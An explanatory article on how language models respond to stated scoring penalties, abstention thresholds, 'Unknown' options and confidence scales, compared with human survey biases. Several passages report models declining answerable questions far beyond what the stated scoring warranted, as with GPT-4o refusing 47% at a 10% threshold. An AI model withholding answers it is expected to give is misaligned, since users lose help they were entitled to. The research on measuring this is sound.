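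Experimenters can sometimes avoid the choice by asking a simpler question. Danz and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only needs to know which outcome a person thinks is most likely should ask for that outcome and pay a bonus if it is right. The 2007 competition study did this by paying people $1 if they guessed their own rank correctly. If a theory predicts that people change their behavior when they think an opponent has more than a 30% chance of choosing some action, the researcher can ask whether the chance is above or below 30%. Such questions yield less information per answer, but the payment is simple enough to explain in full and leaves little room for hedging.

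## Stating penalties and thresholds in a model's prompt

The payment table made the Pittsburgh students' reports less truthful, but prompts for language models usually don't state the scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose including it in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. They compare this to students, who guess more on exams than in everyday life and adjust to how the exam is graded. The proposal works only if models respond to the stated number and not just to the mention of abstaining, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether they do.

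### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues added a short instruction after each question. For a threshold of 75%, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For a threshold of zero, it reads "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." The researchers offered credit for abstaining because they think it is easier to understand than a penalty for errors, and a small test with penalties suggested similar performance. Because the instruction gives the best strategy along with the payoff, a model can follow it without calculating an expected score. The assurance about honest reports similarly helped the Pittsburgh students.

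In February 2026, the researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used default settings, so the results are not a controlled comparison between the models. GPT-4.1 marked each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

The table gives average scores when a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The prompts described an equivalent scoring rule that gave 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining. The last two columns come from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which reprints them beside results for smaller models.

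| Model | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating a penalty of 1 helped every model. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

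Although the scores are negative, they are a considerable improvement. Without any instruction, GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions correctly and 44% incorrectly. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, it would have scored about −3.5, compared with −1.34 when the prompt stated the equivalent rule. A score of −1.34 implies that GPT-5 still got roughly 15% to 20% of the questions wrong. It had become much more cautious, but not cautious enough for a rule that makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

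The instruction never to abstain had a larger effect on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. It declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and 1.5% when it was told to guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its answers to the other questions stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), the reverse of their order on the ordinary test.

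The experiment was mainly meant to find out which kind of test would encourage developers to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues used a method in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the method improved all four models' results at every penalty, raising GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. When the stated penalty was zero, the method picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and it no longer lowered accuracy.

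Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic, since users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that adjusts well to scoring rules stated in its prompt may still misjudge how much an error matters in a conversation without them.

### A line about the reply against a change in the threshold

A model could abstain more under a stated rule simply because the prompt permits abstaining. To separate this effect from a response to the threshold, Moon varied the permission and the threshold independently. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four families of openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The comparison used 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

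Each prompt had either no scoring rule or the rule from Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. Half of the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of questions the models declined to answer.

| Model | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | Reply line, no rule | Reply line, 50% | Reply line, 75% | Reply line, 90% |
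|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

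At a threshold of 75%, the reply line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold. The reply line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

With the reply line, the 12 checkpoints already declined about 93% of the questions at the lowest threshold, so they had little room to decline more. That limit can't be the whole explanation, because abstention also didn't rise without the line, when there was plenty of room. Moon also tested eight other models. In four of them, abstention with the reply line stayed between 38% and 66% and rose by at most 3.4 points.

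Individual questions provide a stricter test than averages. A model that declines a question when answering requires 50% confidence should also decline it when answering requires 90%, if its estimate of being right stays the same. Without the reply line, Moon found violations of this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and on 40.1% for the released OLMo 3 model. In these cases the model was not comparing a fixed estimate with the stated threshold. The threshold may have changed the estimate, or small changes in the prompt may have changed close decisions.

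Decisions were much more consistent with the reply line, mainly because the models declined nearly everything. At a 50% threshold, the released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon made it guess, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. Moon does not count the flat abstention rate as proof of disobedience, because a model that put its chance of being right below 50% on every one of those questions would have been following the rule. But such a model would be poor at telling the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. When Moon instead applied a 50% threshold outside the models, to adjusted versions of their self-assessments, the average checkpoint answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

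Moon also tried several ways of wording the rule at the same 75% threshold.

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident; errors cost 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" below 75%; it earns 0.75 points | 35% |
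| Say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer, with no threshold or scoring | 55% |
| Original rule plus the reply line | 91% |

Abstention rates ranged from 9% to 91% across the instructions that stated a threshold, although a model following the threshold would have declined about the same number of questions under each. Permission to say "I don't know", without scoring, produced more abstention than every version of the rule except the one with the reply line. The three instructions that supplied the phrase "I don't know" led to abstention rates of 24%, 35% and 55%, compared with 20% or less for the three that supplied no phrase. This suggests that small models respond strongly to having words they can copy, although the instructions also differed in other ways.

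The reply line both supplies a phrase and forbids longer replies, and Moon's design can't fully separate the effects of the two. But the request for brevity lowered abstention, so a shorter format alone is unlikely to explain the result.

### Telling the model how likely it is to be right

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chances of being correct, so Moon supplied one, much as the Pittsburgh researchers told their students the odds. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. Moon repeated this for 50 questions, with seven probabilities from 20% to 95% and three thresholds.

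A model that states a probability of 70% should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. If it states 20% or 95%, its decision should be the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the chance of answering in cases where the decision should change, and subtracted the reduction in cases where it should not. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

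This measure penalizes gradual responses. A model that became smoothly more willing to answer as the stated probability rose could switch at the right point and still score only 0.22. Moon therefore also estimated the probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to answer and to abstain. For the released OLMo 3 model, these switching points were 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. They rose with the threshold, but only about a third as much. For the released Tulu 3 model, they were 11%, 7% and 5%, so a stricter rule made it slightly more willing to answer.

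Supplying a probability does not guarantee that a model will use it. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave about equal weight to the stated probability and their own assessment of the answer, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to "true" and "false". The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so their weak response to the threshold is easier to interpret.

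The models did better when Moon removed the question and only described a quiz with a candidate answer. The average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some of the other models responded to the threshold even when the prompt included a real question and answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions. But when these two had to judge their own chances of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points with the reply line in place. They could compare two numbers in the prompt but did not apply that comparison to ordinary questions.

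*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found something similar in frontier models given multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. According to Moon, the models refused more often as the penalty grew but did not choose the options with the highest expected reward. They chose better when given the decision on its own, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

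### Larger models under heavy penalties

Several more capable models have also failed to adjust to stated penalties, so small size may not explain the failure of Moon's models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a procedure called RiskEval to test ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the prompt, they offered 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of a stated number of points for a wrong one, and 0 for the reply "ABSTAIN". They also asked for a numerical confidence. At the highest penalty, 100 points, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence.

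The questions came from three benchmarks of very different difficulty: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). As the penalty rose, abstention stayed low and nearly flat, and the models' stated confidence hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether each decision agreed with the model's stated confidence. On GPQA Diamond with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 68%. The rule required at least 91% confidence to answer, so the model should have declined nearly every question, but its decisions matched the rule 0.5% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67%, and its decisions matched the rule 26% of the time.

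A high match rate can be a sign of overconfidence. Qwen3-Next-Thinking matched the rule 49% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, far more often than GPT-5-mini, but its average confidence was 94% and most of its answers were wrong. Its stated confidence often justified answering, but it still lost points. The experiment therefore found two separate faults. Some models stated moderate confidence and did not act on it, while others stated far more confidence than their accuracy supported.

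Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. Abstention and agreement with the rule barely changed. They conclude that unclear instructions were not the problem, and propose that the models have a deep tendency to answer everything. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment did not test where such a tendency would come from.

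Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, or no penalty. Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, and those with a penalty also told the model to maximize its expected reward.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model ever abstained in about 70,000 answers. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, and even a 6% error rate would produce an average score of about −5 at a penalty of 100. Abstention was also close to zero on GSM8K. On GPQA, however, GPT-4o's abstention rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both increases were far too small for a rule that requires 99% confidence on such difficult questions.

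Two examples show that a model's written reasoning about the penalty can be only loosely connected to its answer. On a salary problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, that an error would lose 5 points, and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then gave a number, which was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on a problem about a family with 7 adopted kittens, a cat that had three times that many, and another cat that had 12. The intended answer is 40, but the model's reasoning cited possible ambiguities and a penalty of 25 points.

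*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) used multiple-choice questions with no correct option, so abstaining was always the right response. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain changed the models' behavior more than the size of the penalty did. This agrees with the results for small models, even though a respondent who noticed that every option was wrong wouldn't need a threshold.

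### Too much abstention at low thresholds

Most of these experiments used high penalties and tested for too little abstention, but a low threshold can reveal too much. In *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models how confident they had to be to answer. Moon reports that the large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. That would follow the rule only if GPT-4o had less than a 10% chance of being right on nearly half of the questions.

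Of these results, this one most resembles hedging, since the model held back answers that the scoring encouraged it to give. It also shows why a rising abstention rate is weak evidence of compliance. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, helped cause it. A model can use its confidence this way and still decline far too many questions because it sets the cutoff too high.

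In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how models choose which questions to decline. Their prompt asked for a confidence figure, explained the scoring, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main comparison, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when c − (1 − c) is greater than 0.4, where c is the chance of being right, so the threshold is 70%. The researchers also made each model guess after abstaining so they could check the answer it had withheld.

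The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the published percentages, even for the prompts that did not mention the payoffs.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |

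I-CALM greatly reduced errors compared with the question alone, and it withheld fewer correct answers than the simple instruction. GPT-5 mini gave 81% of its eventual correct answers at the first opportunity under I-CALM and 47% under the simple instruction. But under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini with I-CALM scored below the 0.40 it would have got by declining every question. The simple instruction, which mentioned no payoffs, scored higher than both.

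The simple instruction still isn't a safe choice for every model, because the three models responded to it very differently. With the same wording, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered about 70%.

Zong and colleagues conclude from further experiments that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of any part of the prompt. Asking for a confidence figure kept models from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles helped them abstain where they were likely to be wrong. The importance of the reward seems to conflict with Moon's finding, because the threshold in the original rule is also the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that both results make sense if models respond to the presence of a reward but only slightly to its size.

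### What could reconcile the results

The clearest disagreement is between Kalai and colleagues, whose four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and Moon, whose small models did not. Differences in the questions are unlikely to explain this. Moon also gave the four released models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same benchmark, with the same rule and grading instructions, and none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Kalai and colleagues used different wording at a threshold of zero, which could account for some of the increase in abstention between zero and the next threshold. The higher thresholds all shared one wording, though, so the frontier models do appear to have responded to the number.

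Model size, and the more extensive training that usually comes with it, is therefore the best explanation for this difference. Moon found some further support for this in three families, where the larger model responded more strongly when the prompt supplied the probability. OLMo 2 32B also scored above zero under the original rule at 75%, unlike any of the 12 small checkpoints, but its abstention rate did not rise with the threshold.

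Model size can't explain why GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely responded in RiskEval, but the wording of the prompts may. Kalai and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues stated the confidence needed to answer, whereas Wang and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues stated only points. A model told about a penalty of 9 has to work out that the threshold is 90% before it can compare that with its confidence. The small test in which penalties worked about as well as credit for abstaining is consistent with this explanation, because the sample penalty instruction that Kalai and colleagues give also states the threshold, telling the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. An experiment that gave large models the same questions and stakes, with and without a stated threshold, would show whether the wording matters.

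The type of question also makes a difference. A model may easily recognize that it doesn't know an obscure date, but a mathematics problem gives it steps to follow, and a multiple-choice question always includes a plausible answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without being told about the scoring, while RiskEval recorded little abstention from it even on much harder questions with severe penalties. But the same model answered 97% of PopQA questions, which also concern obscure facts, so the subject is not the only factor. The prompts in these studies differed enough that the way they asked for an answer may have affected the results as much as the topic did.

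Easy questions can make sensible behavior look like indifference to risk. Most of the models in RiskEval had an average confidence above 97% on GSM8K, and many were right nearly as often. A model that confident should still answer at a penalty of 10, for example. An abstention rate that stays flat as penalties rise is therefore much weaker evidence of indifference to risk on GSM8K than on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam.

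Researchers also count abstentions in different ways. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted a reply as an abstention if it made no real attempt to answer, even if the tested model never said it was abstaining. With the original rule, 7.7% of replies were unannounced abstentions and 12.7% were announced. A simpler program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions in three of the four families. For one experimental reasoning model, the grader found an abstention rate of 20%, while the program found 1%.

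These differences make it risky to compare abstention rates across papers. But they are unlikely to explain the flat results of Mohamadi and colleagues, who also found that the proportion of wrong answers on MedQA and GSM8K barely changed. If models had been abstaining in words that the researchers missed, that proportion should have fallen.

The best models of late 2026 may not fail at high penalties as the models in these experiments did. Kalai and colleagues ran their four models in February 2026, and developers have released considerably stronger ones since. Moon's paper is from November 2026, but its models are small by design, and their training stages are public.

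### How this compares with center bias in people

Moon's test with a supplied probability is the closest counterpart to the Pittsburgh experiment, since in both the researchers supplied the belief and observed how the respondent used it. The released OLMo 3 model also shows a similar kind of compression. All three of its switching points match a weighted average that puts about one third of the weight on the stated threshold and two thirds on a constant of 58%. Danz and colleagues modeled their students' reports in the same way, with less weight on the center. The resemblance is limited because the model compressed the scoring threshold, while the students compressed a probability. The released Tulu 3 model showed no such pattern.

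Students and models usually erred in different directions. Students who saw payoff numbers moved toward 50%, which protected them if the unlikely urn came up. Models facing high penalties mostly gave answers that exposed them to large losses. Models abstained too much when a line in the prompt offered a ready-made reply, or when the threshold was very low. That line had a large effect even when the prompt stated no scoring, so trying to avoid a bad score can't explain it.

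The payment table changed students' reports even though the best report stayed the same. By contrast, in most of the model experiments, the best decision changed with the size of the penalty, but the models' behavior did not. The Ohio State participants are a closer human parallel to the models, because most of them ignored a linear rule that paid them to exaggerate. Their reports stayed honest as a result, while the models incurred avoidable losses by ignoring the penalties.

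None of this shows whether scoring instructions push a model's stated confidence toward 50%. RiskEval applied its penalty to the answer and did not score the stated confidence. An honest respondent would have stated the same confidence at every penalty and changed only whether it answered. The models were therefore right to keep their confidence steady, even when it was far too high. A direct test of bias toward 50% would score the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule and compare prompts that show the payoffs with prompts that don't.

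Splitting a decision into steps helped the models that Wu and colleagues tested, much as the calculator helped the Pittsburgh students. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could already compare a supplied probability with a threshold, but had difficulty doing so when the probability had to come from their own judgment of an answer.

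## Choosing the wording, answer options and scale of the question

Even when nobody mentions points or money, the answer to a probability question can depend on its wording, the list of possible answers, the range of the scale and the starting position of a slider. Researchers who study wording usually ask about real events, for which people may have no exact figure in mind until they hear the question. The researchers therefore can't check reports against known odds the way Danz and colleagues did, so they give different groups different versions of the question and compare the answers. With language models, they can also check how often the answers are right.

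### Ways of saying "I don't know"

When surveys ask for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, many people answer exactly 50. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found an excess of 50s when people had to supply their own number, but not when they chose from a scale that displayed the possible answers. They attribute the excess to some people who have no idea of the answer, think "fifty-fifty" and write down 50.

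A few such answers can badly distort an average. Suppose that everyone with an opinion puts a risk at 5%, but one person in five has no idea and writes 50%. The average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, nearly three times the estimate of those with an opinion. A researcher might conclude that the public greatly exaggerates the risk. The pattern looks like center bias, but it doesn't depend on payoffs, so hiding them wouldn't remove it.

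One remedy for ambiguous 50% answers is to ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The researchers expected 50% to mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with less education or weaker number skills. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, looked at ways to redistribute the excess 50s after a survey. Asking is safer than redistributing where it is possible, since some people who answer 50% mean it.

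A designer can also offer "Unknown" as an answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with logic problems that state some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem in the main test had a definite answer. The problems came from FLD, a computer-generated set, and FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy of the true-or-false answers the models still gave when "Unknown" was available.

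| Model and problem set | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78% | 53% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 62% | 23% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 77% | 54% | 39% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87% | 75% | 19% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84% | 72% | 22% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88% | 79% | 15% | 94% |

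Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with irrelevant words. Models chose "Triangular" and "Cerulean" almost as often, within 6.2 percentage points of the original rate. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty." Moon's "I abstain" line openly meant declining to answer, but models evidently can use a third option to express uncertainty even when its wording doesn't mention it.

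Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option, as well as real uncertainty, produces these abstentions. When they removed the option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the models could still have been unsure about many of these questions. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 66% when k is 32%. Under that assumption, the models were guessing on about two thirds of the questions they had declined. Across the six rows of the table, they got about 91% right on the questions they chose to answer, so "Unknown" separated easier questions from harder ones fairly well.

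Better evidence for their conclusion comes from multiple-choice questions, where the same "Unknown" option had little effect. GPT-5.4-nano answered only 51% of the questions in LogiQA, a set of four-option reasoning problems, correctly, but chose "Unknown" for just 5.6%. If it had used the option whenever it was unsure, it would have chosen it far more often. Relabeling the true-or-false problems as A, B and C barely changed the results, so the lettered format wasn't the reason for the small effect.

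The word "Unknown" is also ambiguous in a logic problem, because it can mean either that the facts don't settle the question or that the respondent can't work out the answer. When the researchers asked the models which they had meant, the models chose the first meaning for 95% to 100% of their abstentions. If those explanations are accurate, many of the abstentions were wrong answers about the logic rather than reports that the model couldn't work out the answer. Both original problem sets include items that the facts don't settle, and the models chose "Unknown" much more often for those. A designer can remove the ambiguity by offering "the facts don't settle this" and "I can't tell" as separate answers.

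Training also seems to affect how often models choose "Unknown". Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, versions trained to follow instructions chose it more often than versions with only pretraining, but the gap largely closed in the biggest models. Models also chose "Unknown" more often on harder problems, although the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

### The list of outcomes

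Forecasting questions often divide the possible outcomes into categories and ask for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's answers lean toward an equal split across the categories they are shown, which the researchers call partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

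A simple model makes the effect easy to calculate. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a weighted mix of the person's support for the event and an equal split. If the equal split has weight w and there are n categories, then

report = (1 − w) × belief + w/n.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that weather caused a late delivery, a 50% chance that equipment did, and a 30% chance that something else did. Let w be 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration. The next version of the form replaces "weather" with "snow" and "flooding", which the manager thinks have chances of 12% and 8%.

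| Cause | Belief | Report with three categories | Report with four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in total | 20% | 25.3% | 32.0% |
| Equipment | 50% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Anything else | 30% | 31.3% | 28.0% |

On the longer form, the manager reports 17.2% for snow and 14.8% for flooding. The manager has learned nothing new about the weather, but its total rises by 6.7 points because weather now takes up two of the four categories and receives half of the equal split instead of a third.

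Fox and Clemen found the bias both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity such as a price. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. Fox and Clemen concluded that older explanations, such as the idea that naming a category makes it easier to think of, could not fully account for the results.

The wording of a question can suggest categories without listing them. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two outcomes, hotter or not, which would get 50% each if the probability were split equally. The second suggests seven possible days, which would get about 14% each. In another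 of their studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the wording that compared the candidate with all the others.

Those studies had 20 to 74 people in each group. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans and called the replication mostly successful. The weather and job-candidate effects reappeared, but the effects were generally weaker than in the original. The wording had no consistent effect on answers to a business question or on people's choice between two bets. The wording of a forecast can therefore shift the stated number without reliably changing what people do.

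*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people judge probabilities, offers a reason why knowledge helps. In this account, people recall or imagine a limited number of cases and combine them with a prior expectation that all outcomes are equally likely. The more cases they draw on, the less the wording matters. Suppose the prior counts as one imaginary case for each outcome. Someone who imagines four weeks, with Sunday the hottest day in one of them, would estimate (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 33% with two outcomes in mind and (1 + 1)/(4 + 7) = 18% with seven. Someone who imagines 40 weeks, with Sunday the hottest day in ten of them, would estimate 26% and 23%.

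If this account is right, the wording changes what respondents believe, and they report that belief honestly. A proper scoring rule can't correct this because it only rewards people for reporting what they believe. The designer has to correct the question, for example by giving half the respondents a different set of categories and comparing the totals.

Partition dependence can also be mistaken for center bias. In a yes-or-no question, the equal split and the middle of the scale are both 50%, so a lean toward 50% could reflect either. With four possible outcomes, the equal split is 25%, so partition dependence would pull each answer toward 25%, while center bias would still pull it toward 50%.

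None of the model experiments described here varied the number of categories in a forecast. In the "Unknown" experiment, models chose the third option about a third of the time on average, but the match with an equal split is probably a coincidence. The rate ranged from 15% to 69% across models and problem sets, and models almost never chose the option on multiple-choice questions.

### Starting positions and anchors

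A slider's handle has to start somewhere on the scale, unless the designer hides it until the respondent clicks. *Where Should I Start?* examined the effect of starting positions in four web survey experiments with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 people. It notes that designers may start the handle in the middle on the assumption that this is unbiased. In a probability question, however, a handle left in the middle records 50% whether the person believes 50%, has no idea or skipped the question. Hiding the handle at least identifies the people who skipped. Starting position is a separate choice from the one varied in the Pittsburgh and Ohio State experiments, which was whether people clicked on a slider or typed a number.

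An anchor is a number that people see before answering and that pulls their estimates toward it. Van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) tested anchors in an online experiment with 732 people. Some participants gave a single estimate, while others spread probability over a range of possible values. The anchor had less effect on people who gave a whole distribution, but it still changed the average, spread and shape of their answers. Those who saw an anchor first gave narrower distributions than those who saw none. A designer who includes a sample answer such as "for example, 70%" therefore risks shifting people's estimates and making them look more certain.

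A model may copy example scores from its prompt. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 11 models with 17 ways of asking for confidence. Some prompts included five solved examples with confidence scores of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%, chosen to cover most of the scale. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, copied these scores so often that the researchers discarded every reply, from any model, whose score matched an example in its prompt. The examples also made confidence scores less reliable in the other small models but more reliable in the larger ones.

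The copying resembles an extreme form of anchoring, although people usually shift their answers toward an anchor rather than repeat it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the copying may no longer be common. A designer can easily check for it by changing the example scores and seeing whether the answers change to match.

### The range of the scale

Most researchers who ask a model for its confidence use a scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested that choice on six models with 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The prompt asked for an answer, then a whole number for confidence, and labeled the bottom of the scale "no confidence at all" and the top "absolute certainty."

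| Model | Commonest score | Share of replies with that score | Share with the three commonest | Accuracy at the commonest score | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% | 78% |
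| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% | 68% |

Every model relied on a few round numbers, and none used more than 28 of the 101 available scores. Each model's most common score was also too high and gave little information about the particular answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100, it was right 79% of the time, almost the same as its overall accuracy.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, found similar clustering when smaller models made 2,100 grading decisions about students' conversations with a mathematics chatbot. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used 3 different confidence scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 and GPT-5.4-nano used 36. Using more scores didn't guarantee that a model's confidence better separated correct grades from incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect grade, Claude Haiku reported higher confidence in the correct one about 86% of the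 time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4-nano and 68% for Gemini Flash-Lite, counting ties as half.

Dai and Wang then varied the number of steps in the scale. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for how well the model did on the task. A score of 1 would mean the confidence reports captured all the available information. The average score was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. The 0–20 scale scored higher than 0–100 for all six models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B, by 0.03 to 0.08.

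A 0–20 scale should lose little detail, because each step is worth 5 percentage points and between 89% and 97% of the models' scores on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five. The shorter scale also seems to reduce clustering, since GPT-5.2 spread its answers on MMLU much more evenly over 0–20 than over 0–100. Dai and Wang point out that research on people favors even fewer steps, usually five to seven.

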